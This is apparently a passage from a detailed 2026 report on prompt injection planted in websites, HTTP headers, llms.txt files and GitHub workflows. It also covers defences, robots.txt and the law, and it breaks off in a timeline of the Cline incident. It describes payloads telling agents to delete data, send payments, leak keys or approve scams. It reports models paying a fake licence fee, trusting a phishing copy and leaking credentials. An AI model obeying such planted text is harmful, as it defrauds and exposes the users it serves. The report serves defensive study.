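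The two groups also differ on visibility. Unit 42 classed 37.8% of its cases as plain visible text, while Khodayari's team could confirm only 1.5% of its own as visible. Half of the team's collection was in headers, which none of Unit 42's delivery methods involves, so that half can't be compared. But even among texts that were still in the displayed part of a page, the team found only 8% visible. Its strict test for visibility may explain part of the remaining gap. Two of the cases Unit 42 describes as visible were in page footers.

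Unit 42 put 85.2% of the methods used to get past a model's safeguards under "social engineering", meaning persuasion or deception. It gives the same label to Eric Bailey's hidden line, which simply tells the model to ignore its instructions. The figure therefore doesn't establish, as trackr.live takes it to, that most authors use persuasion instead of such commands.

### Counts from 2026

Two newer projects searched places where site owners can address machines. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports a scan done for Signals Corps, which sells security software for agents. The scan covered the headers of 217,097,223 responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. It found 7,959 sites that sent a header written for AI systems, and 7,271 of them used it to point agents to another resource, usually a guidance file. Only 30 sites sent an injection attempt, and 22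 of those were pranks.

Relative to the number of pages scanned, the thirty sites Andrews found are of a similar order to the earlier study's Common Crawl results. That study found header text on 1,600 hosts, but most of them came from Censys and Shodan. Common Crawl contributed at most 285, from more than five times as many pages as Andrews scanned. An agent that follows links and search results is more likely to visit the kind of server that Common Crawl reaches than an unlinked one found by a network scan.

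Andrews found another 1,709 sites that sent headers matching the scan's AI-related keywords but not meant for AI systems. A detector that relied on header names alone would have wrongly flagged 910 of them.

The other place is llms.txt, a file in which a site offers guidance to AI systems. In *What llms.txt files tell AI agents*, published a week after the header scan, Signals Corps reported that two of the files from 113,457 sites contained injection attempts. Common Crawl did a larger study, *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). It requested the file from a random sample of several million hosts, and from others already known to have one, and collected 584,107 files containing text. These came from 566,746 hosts, according to the full report, *What is actually inside llms.txt*.

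A phrase search put ten of these files in the most serious class. Common Crawl's staff read all ten and found that six were false alarms, including an engineer's blog about how language models work. Of the four genuine ones, one was a clearly labelled trap set by a security researcher and another was a joke about crawler logs. The third contained an instruction for the reader to become a catgirl. The fourth contained instructions for the model to behave like a dog and to fetch and include a second file, which could have held further instructions. The staff judged that someone with technical knowledge had planted each of the four to make a point.

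That makes about 7 genuine cases per million files, compared with 18 per million sites for Signals Corps. These rates are based on only four and two cases, so the difference could easily be chance. Both are close to the main survey's 11 hosts per million, even though owners write llms.txt files specifically for machines to read.

The rate in the same collection depends heavily on the definition used. Common Crawl found 3,793 files with mild steering, such as a request to concentrate on certain pages, and 102 with promotional orders, such as always recommending the company's product. Including the promotional orders would raise the rate from 7 to about 180 per million files, and including the mild steering as well would raise it to nearly 6,700. A search for override phrases misses polite requests to recommend a product, though these can mislead a user as much as cruder commands can.

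These files may reach few AI systems. Common Crawl cites an Ahrefs study of 137,210 domains, which found that 97% of the llms.txt files on them had never been requested by any program.

| Count | Material searched | Planted text found | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues, October 2025 | 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts | 9,676 pages, 285 hosts | 8 pages, 11 hosts |
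| Google, November 2025 to February 2026 | Common Crawl snapshots | Not published | Not published |
| Palo Alto Networks, March 2026 | Its own telemetry | Shares only | Not published |
| Common Crawl, July 2026 | 584,107 llms.txt files | 4 files | 7 files |
| Andrews, September 2026 | Headers of 217 million responses | 30 sites | Number of sites scanned not published |
| Signals Corps, October 2026 | llms.txt files on 113,457 sites | 2 sites | 18 sites |

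### What the counts miss

Phrase searches are good at finding stock commands but little else. The plausible stories that, in OpenAI's experience, still work need not contain any familiar phrase, so the searches may miss a larger share of the effective text than of the crude text. This weakens any argument from these scans that planted instructions are mostly crude.

The phrases are also mainly English, but about a quarter of the files in Common Crawl's llms.txt collection were in other languages, with 106 languages in all. Text searches don't find instructions inside images, which matter to agents that work from screenshots. Unit 42 described a page that stored its instructions in encoded form and assembled them only once a browser had loaded it, so a phrase search of the stored page would miss them too.

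Cloaking (showing machines and people different versions of a page) could hide the most carefully targeted text. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a hostile site could serve an instruction only to certain agents and give Common Crawl's crawler a harmless page. Sites can already make that distinction. Andrews found 139 that sent a header recording whether they classed the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them did so for Common Crawl's crawler. The header doesn't show that they changed the page, and nobody has published a count of sites that plant instructions this way.

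Social media is the largest known gap in the count. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or tell crawlers to stay out, which excludes most of LinkedIn, Facebook and X. Google noted that people had already seen planted instructions on social media, but it left those for a separate study. Users write nearly everything on those platforms, so including them would probably make the share of instructions planted by site owners much lower.

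Common Crawl also obeys robots.txt. Site owners who object strongly to AI companies have reason both to block Common Crawl and to plant instructions for crawlers that ignore the block. Counts based on the archive may therefore be too low for protest text as well as attacks.

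## Site owners who address agents on purpose, and the rules that apply

Many site owners who plant instructions are protecting something, but their text often does more than refuse access. A request for endless nonsense, for example, can harm an agent that reads it, unlike a request not to train on the page. Owners can also state their wishes more politely, for example in robots.txt, but this works only if AI companies choose to comply.

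### What owners want from agents

In the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, most notices refusing reuse concern either personal information, such as profiles and biographies, or copyrighted work. The personal information notices appear on far more hosts, although a copied server configuration may account for many of those hosts. The copyright notices are clustered on fewer hosts, which the researchers take as a sign of larger publishers.

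Some of these refusals also make more aggressive demands. One published example forbids training on a page and then tells the model to delete itself. Another asks for random numbers and adds that anyone who trains on the site gives up all their own intellectual property. A third asks AI systems not to train on a song but to stream it billions of times. The researchers classified all three as data protection, so that label describes the writer's grievance and can cover instructions as well as notices.

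Text meant to expose automated visitors is usually milder. A job advertisement may ask any AI system writing an application to begin by saying it is a bot, and tell human readers to ignore the instruction. Owners put similar tests in forums, sign-up forms and support chats. An agent that complies harms nobody except perhaps the applicant it works for. But the test can't distinguish a fully automated applicant from a person who pasted the advertisement into a chatbot for help with the wording.

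Google found that some site owners wanted to guide AI summaries rather than prevent them, and called this "helpful guidance". Help Net Security describes an example in which the owner asks for summaries that tell readers to check the facts themselves. Google considers this benign, but notes that the same method could add false information or send readers to another site.

Google's category for deterring AI agents ranges from plain requests not to crawl a site to a trap that wastes a visitor's time. The trap tries to lure agents to a second page that never stops loading text. A person would close the tab, but an unattended agent keeps waiting until its software times out, and its owner may pay for that time.

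The claim of self-defence fits the refusals and the tests for bots well. It fits the endless page less well, because customers' agents can get caught there too, and it doesn't fit commands to delete files, because those commands protect nothing on the site. Khodayari's team inferred purposes from the wording and did not ask the owners, so the evidence on motive comes mainly from the few owners, such as Eric Bailey, who have explained themselves.

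### Traps for agents that attack

Some researchers propose planting text for agents that are breaking into a network, a case where self-defence is easier to argue. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, introduced a system that sets up decoy services and uses prompt injection to mislead the attacking agent.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) tested a wider set of 15 techniques. Some hide valuable parts of a system from an agent, some lure it into revealing itself, and others trap it in loops or persuade it to give up. Only one technique needs prompt injection, while eleven rely on false information, such as a note that makes a dead end look promising.

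The researchers first put 249 pieces of deceptive text into 17 kinds of material that an attacker might read, such as logs and configuration files. They showed these to three AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), each tested with four models from 2024. The text had its intended effect between 55% and 68% of the time, depending on the model. False information counted as effective if the agent only added it to its notes, which is easier to achieve than stopping an attack.

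The researchers then let one tool, running on GPT-4o, attack 11 practice machines, three times each with the defence and three times without. Every attack on a defended machine failed, which they report as a 100% success rate for the defence. However, even without the defence, the tool never completed the first break-in on four of the machines, so only the other seven show that the defence made a difference.

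Adding an explicit command to the deceptive text generally made it less effective, often because the model or its provider recognised the manipulation. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues therefore doubt that prompt injection is a reliable long-term defence. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) also notes that developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection.

Newer agents seem harder to stop. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) tested eight agents built on current models, with 48 runs in each condition. The agents reached their target in 46 runs with no defence, 44 with a fixed decoy and 38 with a decoy that adapted to what the agent did. These results suggest that static text alone may now achieve little, although they are not a direct retest of the defence in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, which was more complex than the fixed decoy.

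These defences are also a poor model for public websites. Wang and colleagues put their decoy at an address that normal visitors have no reason to open, so almost anyone who found it was probably looking for a way in. A shop or blog can't separate visitors this way, because customers' agents and unwanted crawlers read the same pages.

### How well robots.txt works

A robots.txt file names crawlers and lists the parts of a site that each may fetch, though compliance is voluntary. Site owners have used the format since 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, published it as RFC 9309 in 2022. Ordinary software can read the file before it requests a page, so the rules never need to enter a model's context.

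Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (2025), collected 582,281 robots.txt files from popular sites. About 7% named at least one of the 18 AI-related bots they studied. Many owners had not kept up with the growing list of bots. Of 98 sites whose published terms forbid AI training, none blocked every training bot in its robots.txt file, and 18 allowed all of them. A company could therefore obey robots.txt and still take text from a site whose owner objects.

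The team also tested whether ChatGPT would obey robots.txt. In March 2025 they asked it to summarise a page on their own server. The server's robots.txt file disallowed that page for ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches pages at a user's request. The server logged the bot requesting robots.txt and then the forbidden page within the same second, although OpenAI said in its documentation at the time that the bot honoured such rules. This is clear evidence of one violation, but it doesn't show how often the bot ignored the file or whether it still does.

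In an earlier test, Cui and colleagues asked ChatGPT about current prices and rankings on five commercial sites that barred the bot, and compared the answers with figures they had collected in May 2024. ChatGPT answered between 36% and 60% of the questions correctly, depending on the site. The researchers count this as a violation too, but some of the answers could have come from other sites with the same information.

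*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) monitored AI crawlers for six months on two test sites with different robots.txt files. Most large AI companies respected the files, but some smaller AI apps and crawlers did not.

Companies also disagree about whether robots.txt should apply when a person asks for a page. Cui and colleagues report that Perplexity openly exempts its bot from robots.txt for such requests, treating it more like a browser than a crawler. An unattended agent falls between the two, because its owner asked for the visits but may have done so months ago.

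### llms.txt and the shared opt-out

An owner can use an llms.txt file to guide AI systems openly instead of hiding text in a page. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a system of consent and payment for agents' access, calls this and similar files "declarations with nothing behind them". A model also has to interpret the file's sentences, as it would those on any other page.

Traditional robots.txt rules control which pages a crawler may fetch, but not how a company may use them afterwards. According to *terms.txt*, more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so a site owner who blocks a bot to prevent training may also remove the site from search results.

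The IETF set up a working group in January 2025 to create a standard way to state preferences about AI use. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains that the group expected to finish that September, but its final call for comments brought objections it had not anticipated. By March 2026 the group was cutting disputed terms to reach agreement on a smaller version. The draft vocabulary of August 2026, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary*, still carries a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. The finished standard would also have no enforcement mechanism, because creating one is not part of the group's work, according to its IETF meeting summary.

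At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a simpler signal. Kelley, who works at Anthropic, proposes in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* that owners refuse AI training with an ordinary robots.txt rule that names a purpose instead of a bot. The proposal is an individual draft that the working group has not adopted. Cooper (2026) says in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the announcements and much of the press coverage left out how the signal relates to the unfinished standard.

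The companies will apply the opt-out differently. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises to honour it when training foundational models and aims to implement it "in the coming months". Google will also apply it to grounding, the use of web pages to support Gemini's answers, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Rijo also reports that Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will have to switch.

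A shared refusal should remove one reason for planting protest text, at least against these four companies. It won't help an owner who wants to turn away an agent that reads a page for one user and doesn't use it to train a model.

### Wishes as information, not orders

An agent that ignored all text addressed to AI systems would skip the request for a banana bread recipe in the wholesaler's reviews, but it would also skip a notice asking AI systems not to copy the reviewers' names. Both come from strangers, and the agent can't tell them apart by how polite they are, since an attacker can be polite too.

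Agents could treat a site's wishes as information and never as orders. The café's agent would note that the site objects to having names copied. It would then follow the café owner's instructions, or a rule its developer had set in advance, on whether to leave the names out. An attacker would gain nothing by sounding official, because no wording could give a page authority over the agent. Developers could still promise to honour certain notices, so site owners wouldn't have to trick a model into respecting them.

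Site owners have good reason to object to this arrangement, because it lets the people who benefit from ignoring the notice decide whether to follow it. If the agent runs unattended and its developer has set no rule, that decision may never be made.

It also protects agents less than it seems to. Most of the techniques in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* worked by giving the agent false information rather than commands. A false notice that the wholesaler had stopped selling flour could change the café's order in the same way. Developers also can't guarantee that a model will always treat a notice as information.

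Fixed signals avoid much of this problem. A robots.txt rule can only allow or refuse access, and ordinary software can act on it. At worst, a false rule keeps an agent away from a page it should have read, so these signals work well for refusals. Helpful guidance needs whole sentences, so agents will still have to weigh it as they would any other claim on a page.

### What the law says

No court appears to have decided who is liable when an AI agent acts on an instruction planted in public content, but existing law gives some indication. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for false information its chatbot gave a customer, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for itself. But no outsider had manipulated that chatbot, and the tribunal handles small claims, so its decision doesn't bind other courts.

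An agent can also commit its owner to a purchase. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. If the seller planted the instruction that caused the order, the owner would probably raise fraud as a defence. If a third party planted it, an innocent seller would have a better claim to be paid, and the owner might have to seek compensation from whoever wrote the instruction or from the agent's developer.

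Official guidance has so far concentrated on prevention. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises limiting an agent's powers, but this doesn't settle who pays when developers fail to do so. Khodayari and colleagues likewise say that the ultimate responsibility for prevention lies with agent developers. Their view concerns who can best reduce the risk, though a court might consider it when deciding whether a developer was careless.

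Site owners who only state a refusal face little legal risk, and in the European Union the refusal can have legal force. Under the 2019 copyright directive, rights holders can reserve their work from commercial text and data mining, and for online material the reservation should be machine-readable. Robots.txt has less force under US law. In the publisher Ziff Davis's lawsuit against OpenAI, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that ignoring the file did not amount to bypassing a technical access control.

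Deterrent text that causes damage could be unlawful. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly cause the transmission of information or a command and, by doing so, intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Damage includes harm to the integrity or availability of data. A planted command to delete files might violate the Act, but a defendant could argue that the agent fetched the text itself, that the model could have ignored it, or that the text was a joke.

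The UK's Computer Misuse Act may apply to planted text more easily. It covers recklessness as well as intent, applies to causing someone else's system to act, and doesn't require the author to have a particular computer in mind. An author who didn't know which agents would read a deletion command could therefore commit an offence. Requests for random numbers would be much harder to prosecute, since they usually spoil only one answer.

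Neither law exempts site owners who are defending themselves against crawlers. No reported decision seems to have applied either law to deterrent text, such as the line in jqwik that told coding agents to delete a developer's tests. The maintainer's warning in the release notes might help show openness, but it would also be evidence that the maintainer meant the line to work.

Defenders who strike back at attackers face the same uncertainty. Some techniques in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* get the attacking agent to run the defender's code on the attacker's machine. The researchers tested these techniques only in isolated environments. Their ethics section discusses possible misuse by attackers, but not whether a defender could lawfully use them on a real network.

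## Web pages that tried to make agents pay, approve or destroy

Most of the published malicious cases come from the security companies Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint and Zscaler. They found pages written to make agents approve a scam, send money, delete files or give away secrets. Zscaler also tested two such pages on its own agent, and a few models paid or trusted the wrong site. No published case appears to identify a person or company that lost money or data because an agent obeyed an instruction on a web page.

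### The scam advertisement and its AI reviewer

Advertising platforms check advertisements before running them, and may use AI for some of the checking. In December 2025, Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks reported a page aimed at an AI reviewer of this kind. The page sold "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments, and its buttons led to a shop at another address. Its code contained 24 attempts to make the reviewer approve the advertisement, only one of which had to get past the filters and persuade the model. They included claims that a compliance team had already cleared the advertisement, requests repeated in several languages, and imitations of the reviewer's own finished verdict.

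The author had also labelled attempts by method in the page's code, so the page may be a run through a list of known tricks rather than a sign of growing sophistication, as Unit 42 sees it. The criminal purpose is clearer here than in most of the other cases because the same page also tried to take people's money.

Nobody has shown that the trick worked. Unit 42 doesn't name a platform that received the advertisement, and says "we are not aware of any confirmed real-world instances" of such an attack succeeding against a deployed reviewer. But AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* calls it the first documented case of prompt injection "used successfully to defeat a commercial AI moderation system". SoftwareSeni's *IPI in the Wild* also says that the text manipulated a review agent into approving the advertisement. Unit 42's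 heading may have caused the confusion. It refers to the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but the paragraph below it says only that the text was designed to achieve one.

It would be hard to tell when planted text had got a scam advertisement approved, because human and automated reviewers also let some scams through for ordinary reasons. The victims, people who bought the glasses, would have no reason to suspect that an AI system had played a part.

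### Unit 42's other cases

The March 2026 article describes twelve more cases. The instructions in four are mild: two request useless output, one requests a glowing review of a spa, and one tells hiring software that a candidate is extremely qualified. The instructions in the other eight request actions that could do real harm, and four of these involve money.

In one of the four payment cases, code in the landing page of an AI service tells an agent to take the user to a paid plan and start a Google login. Another, on a site that offers 3D models, asks for a donation through Stripe. The third presents the purchase of a $45 pair of running shoes as an urgent system test that the agent will fail unless it buys them at once. The fourth, on two related sites, asks for $5,000 through PayPal.

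These requests target agents that can pay, such as a shopping assistant with a saved card. Unit 42 rates all four as high severity, but they differ in apparent intent. A business that plants text to sell its own subscription is behaving badly, but its customer would receive a subscription, whereas a stranger who asks for $5,000 offers nothing in return.

The phishing case does not require the agent to have a payment tool. A page imitating a well-known betting site says in its visible footer that it is the only trusted official site for users in India. An AI search assistant that repeated this claim would send its users to the impostor without taking any action that needs approval.

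Two pages contain instructions to delete data. One has a short line telling the reader to delete its database. The other tells AI systems to stop scraping, and includes commands to erase a computer's files and overload it until it crashes. Only an agent with access to a database or a command line could carry these out. Unit 42 says the second page was meant to block AI analysis or data extraction, so its author may well be another site owner fighting scrapers, but the commands could destroy a bystander's work.

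The last of the eight is a copyright notice on a personal website, with added text for AI systems that work for a company. Unit 42 classifies it as an attempt to obtain sensitive information, such as a list of the company's contacts. The attempt would work only on an agent that can read internal records and either send them out or put them in an answer that the site's owner can see.

For none of the eight does Unit 42 report an agent that complied.

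### Forcepoint's ten payloads

Sewani's April 2026 article for Forcepoint lists ten pages, which the company found by searching live sites for four stock phrases. The kinds of agent named below are partly inferred from what each request would require.

| What the text asks for | Agent that could do it | Sewani's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Send a secret access key and keep quiet about a "flag" | One that holds keys or passwords | Theft of keys |
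| Refuse questions about the page on copyright grounds and write a poem about corn | Any that summarises pages | Suppression of answers |
| Open an administration page for a supposed security check | One that can browse, especially while logged in | Unauthorised navigation |
| Send the user to a named site | Any that answers questions | Traffic hijacking |
| Credit the site's author, suggest consulting work and mention cows | Any that summarises pages | Unauthorised promotion |
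| Delete a folder, apparently of backups | A coding assistant with a command line | Destruction of data |
| Send $5,000 through PayPal | One that can make payments | Financial fraud |
| Change the content of the answer | Any that summarises pages | A probe for vulnerable systems |
| Give a standard refusal | Any that summarises or moderates pages | Suppression of answers |
| Donate through a Stripe link | One that can make payments | Donation fraud |

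Only four of the ten payloads were aimed at money, secrets or deletion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of the ten as "fairly innocuous", including the copyright refusal and the consulting pitch.

Several of these pages have a more ordinary explanation than the one Sewani gives. In hacking contests, a "flag" is the hidden answer players must find, so the request for a key may belong to a practice puzzle. If the administration page is on the author's own site, an agent that opened it would mainly reveal itself to the author, which is how a trap for bots works. The page that asks for a refusal has a code comment describing its contents as "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the comment is meant to mislead anyone who inspects the code, but the page could also be a joke, as the comment says.

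In their survey, Khodayari and colleagues found a template that closely matches the text that sends users to another site, with the same request and the same ending. It appeared 1,262 times, all on one host. Sewani calls this kind of concealed redirect one of the most widely deployed patterns, but only one site owner may be using that particular wording.

Sewani also suggests that one hidden paragraph, which several sites supposedly share, may be a probe for finding vulnerable AI systems before an attack. The article doesn't list the other sites or show that anyone collected the results, and the text would work as a probe only if there were a way to collect them.

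### Some of the pages are the same

The $5,000 request is in both reports. The lists of sites that Unit 42 and Sewani published have one address in common, the PayPal page, so Forcepoint's case is a second sighting of a page that Unit 42 had described the month before. The two donation requests both use a page's metadata and a Stripe link, but they are on different sites.

Unit 42's list shows that the PayPal account has the same name as one of the two sites that carry the request, which casts doubt on Sewani's view that the author of the PayPal page meant it for immediate use. A careless thief might use the same name, but it would also be natural for a site owner who planted the request as a joke or an experiment and didn't expect to receive $5,000. In either case, the text would be just as dangerous to an agent that obeyed it.

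A third report, which Zscaler published in July, includes the running-shoe page from Unit 42's March list in a larger group of fraudulent sites. Adding up the cases in the three reports would therefore count that page twice.

### A $3 licence for software that didn't need one

The first of two campaigns that Zscaler found used a site that posed as documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. The site's author had filled the page with terms that a developer might search for when an installation failed, so a coding agent looking for a fix could find the site near the top of the results.

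According to the page, the error came from a missing licence key, which cost $3. Text hidden from visitors and metadata meant for search engines presented the purchase to AI systems as a routine step in fixing it. The agent could pay by card through Stripe or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page generated a fake key.

This request is more plausible than the one for $5,000 because it arrives while the agent is working on the problem the payment is supposed to solve, and developers do sometimes have to buy licences. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's research director, Amit Banker, suggested another reason for the low price, which is that payments of $1 to $5 may be small enough to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits people set for their agents.

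The site showed human visitors the same payment options, so the fraud could work without an agent. It would be impossible to tell from a payment to the wallet alone whether a person or an agent had made it.

Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. The sites' supposed purposes included restaurant bookings, visa applications and the running shoes. According to SC Media, others in the group included requests for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. The shared account is better evidence of organised activity than the similar wording in Sewani's cases, but its owner is still unknown.

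To test the page, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments. It told the agent to help developers and decide for itself which tools to use, set no spending limit, and ran it in a sealed environment without real money. Zscaler tried 26 language models in the agent, and four of them paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

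Four of the 26 models, about 15%, made the payment, but Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so the figure doesn't show how often they would comply. The same model might pay on one run and refuse on another. The setup was also close to a worst case. Requiring a user to approve each purchase, as Banker recommends, could have stopped all four payments.

It is also unclear how much the planted instruction contributed to the payments. Zscaler doesn't report a run that removed the text for AI systems and kept only the visible demand for a licence fee. Some models might have paid anyway, simply because the page misstated the software's price.

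### The imitation cryptocurrency service

The second campaign Zscaler reported used a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a lookalike address. The copy contained hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it first for people who wanted to log in, download a wallet or find out whether DeBank was safe. The hidden text also included fake signs of trust, such as a user score of 9.9 out of 10, according to SC Media. Comments in the page's code listed Microsoft's Bing Chat and Copilot among the intended readers.

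In the copy, agents were asked for a recommendation, not money. Any loss would come later, if a user followed the recommendation and entered login details or connected a wallet.

Zscaler removed the payment tools from its agent, gave the same number of models the text of one or more pages, and asked them which addresses they could trust for DeBank.

| Pages the model received | Models that trusted the copy |
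|---|---|
| The copy and the real DeBank site | None of 26 |
| The copy and other sources, but not the real site | GPT-5.4 |
| The copy alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Zscaler combines the two conditions and reports 2 failures out of 26, though only one model failed in each. Each of those two models passed the test that the other failed. With so few failures, chance is a reasonable explanation for this odd pattern, and the result is weak evidence about which of the two is safer.

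The test was probably easier than ordinary use in one respect, because Zscaler asked the models to identify the trusted addresses, which gave them a reason to look for an impostor. A user who asks an assistant for the DeBank login page gives it no such warning. But an assistant with a working search tool would often find the real site too, and none of the models preferred the copy when they had both sites.

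Several of the models that failed either test were already old in July 2026, and newer ones have since come out. The results show that these two pages could mislead some models still available that summer, but not how likely they are to mislead an agent running on a current model.

### What has appeared since July

Criminals have begun to sell tools for this kind of attack. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report by the security company Proofpoint, describes advertisements, posted on closed forums, for software that generates emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for AI agents. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

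One of the planned methods would put the instructions into online advertisements. An example Proofpoint obtained had an instruction in an image's text description for an agent to collect passwords from files on the user's computer. Advertisements load from elsewhere when a visitor opens a page, so planted text could appear on sites whose owners had nothing to do with it. In the café example, the wholesaler's site could show the agent a malicious advertisement even if none of its reviews were malicious.

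Proofpoint saw the tools and some tests but did not report any victims. It considered the methods experimental and doubted that an agent would even process the instruction in one of the sample PDFs. It suggested that deceiving people still works well, which is why criminals had not moved to targeting AI systems in large numbers. In November, Underhill (2026) repeated in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that Proofpoint had not found wide use of these attacks, but the article relies on the July research, so it isn't new evidence about the autumn.

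The clearest new campaign came by email. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoice fraud that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The messages demanded about $88,000 on behalf of a cybersecurity company, offered a discount that was about to expire, and mostly went to financial controllers. They also contained invisible text for AI agents that summarise or act on email. Like the fake documentation site, the campaign combined text for agents with an ordinary fraud aimed at people. But the senders chose their targets and emailed them the text, so this was active delivery rather than an instruction waiting on a public page.

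No web campaign on the scale of Zscaler's ten linked sites appears to have come to light between July and early December 2026.

### The search for a confirmed loss

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns Zscaler documented resulted in "financial losses" and classes them as an incident in which harm had already occurred. The entry's labels show that an AI system wrote it, and the OECD warns that the monitor's contents are not its official views. Zscaler's own post reports no losses, and the only payments it describes agents making are the simulated ones in its test.

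Ethereum transfers are public, so the wallet in the fake documentation provides rare evidence of what happened outside a test. Zscaler found that the wallet had received payments, but for more than the page requested, and suspected that its owner had used it in earlier attacks. SC Media says that none of the payments was for the requested 0.0012 ether. This suggests that no human or agent had paid the licence fee in cryptocurrency by the time of the investigation.

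The page also accepted cards, and card payments leave no public record. Only PayPal and the account holder could see whether the $5,000 request brought in any money. A person whose agent spent $3 on a useless key might not notice the charge, or might not think it worth reporting.

Deleted files would be easier to notice than a small payment, but their owner would still have to work out why the agent deleted them, since agents also delete things by mistake. To connect the deletion to a web page, an investigator would need a record of what the agent read just before it acted and a copy of the page as it was then.

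## Repositories, reviews and feeds that agents read unattended

The fraudulent sites that Zscaler found had to rank well in searches before any agent would read them. An attacker who posts on a code-sharing site, in a shop's reviews or on a forum can skip that step, because agents already read those pages as part of their tasks. People and software also trust these sites' addresses. A company can stop its support agent from opening unknown websites, but the agent still needs to read customers' complaints.

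A new post can trigger many of the agents that monitor repositories, reviews and feeds, so one may read an attacker's instructions within minutes. If the agent replies in public, the attacker can also see whether the instructions worked and try again. However, the site's operator can delete the post, close the account or screen material before it appears.

The survey by Khodayari and colleagues found planted text on 285 hosts in Common Crawl. Of these, 81 had it in comments and other user interactions, and another 25 had it in listings that third parties supplied. Text from strangers therefore appeared on 37% of the affected hosts, although site operators controlled about four fifths of the instances.

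### Agents that sort bug reports

GitHub is a site where programmers store code and work on it together. On most public projects, anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a bug or ask for a feature. GitHub also runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a project. Maintainers increasingly put AI agents into these workflows to sort new issues, label proposed changes and answer questions. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* found such agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in thousands of public workflows.

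In December 2025 the security company Aikido described a weakness in many GitHub workflows that run AI agents. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* traces it to workflows that copied a stranger's text into the agent's prompt, gave the agent tools that could change the project or run commands, and left passwords or access keys within its reach. Some workflows also let any GitHub user trigger the agent. Each of these choices has an ordinary purpose, and the danger comes from combining them.

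Google's project for Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, had this weakness. Aikido made a private copy of the project, gave it test credentials and posted an issue containing planted instructions. The agent followed the instructions and put the credentials into the text of the issue, where anyone could have read them if the copy had been public. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

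Daelman calls this the first confirmed real-world demonstration that prompt injection can compromise such automation, and says the flaw affects at least five Fortune 500 companies. Aikido attacked only its own copy of the real workflows, and did not report that anyone had exploited the five companies' vulnerable set-ups. Underhill (2025), in *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions*, described the threat as "already observed in real-world workflows", which was true of the weakness but not of attacks.

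By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents for GitHub run only when the person who triggers them has permission to change the project, but maintainers can remove this limit. When Aikido tested Anthropic's agent with the limit removed, an outsider who could trigger it was almost always able to obtain a privileged access key. OpenAI's agent became vulnerable only if the maintainer also weakened a second setting. Wiz later found ways for outsiders to get past some of the optional restrictions. It also found insecure settings in projects that together had more than 200,000 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark).

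Whether an agent that follows planted instructions does any damage also depends on the system it runs in. *GitInject* (2026), which tested attacks in real workflows, criticises earlier research for using simulated tools. A simulation leaves out the network rules that may block the transfer of stolen data, the way the workflow stores its credentials, and the exact permissions of the agent's access key. An attack that works in simulation may therefore fail on a real project. Aikido's copy reproduced more of these conditions than a simulation would, but it could still differ from each vulnerable company's set-up.

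### The unauthorised release of Cline

An attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, came much closer to showing real damage from this weakness. The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the flaw in late December 2025 and described it, with dates, in *Clinejection*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds an AI agent that sorts new GitHub issues and can run commands. Any GitHub user can trigger it. |
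| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately, and gets no substantive reply to this or to later messages. |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in ways that suggest tampering. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the findings. Cline removes the agent the same day and tries to replace its credentials. |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working credentials for publishing Cline. |
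| 11 February | Cline says that it has replaced all its publishing credentials. |
| 17 February | Somebody uses an old credential to publish an unauthorised version. |

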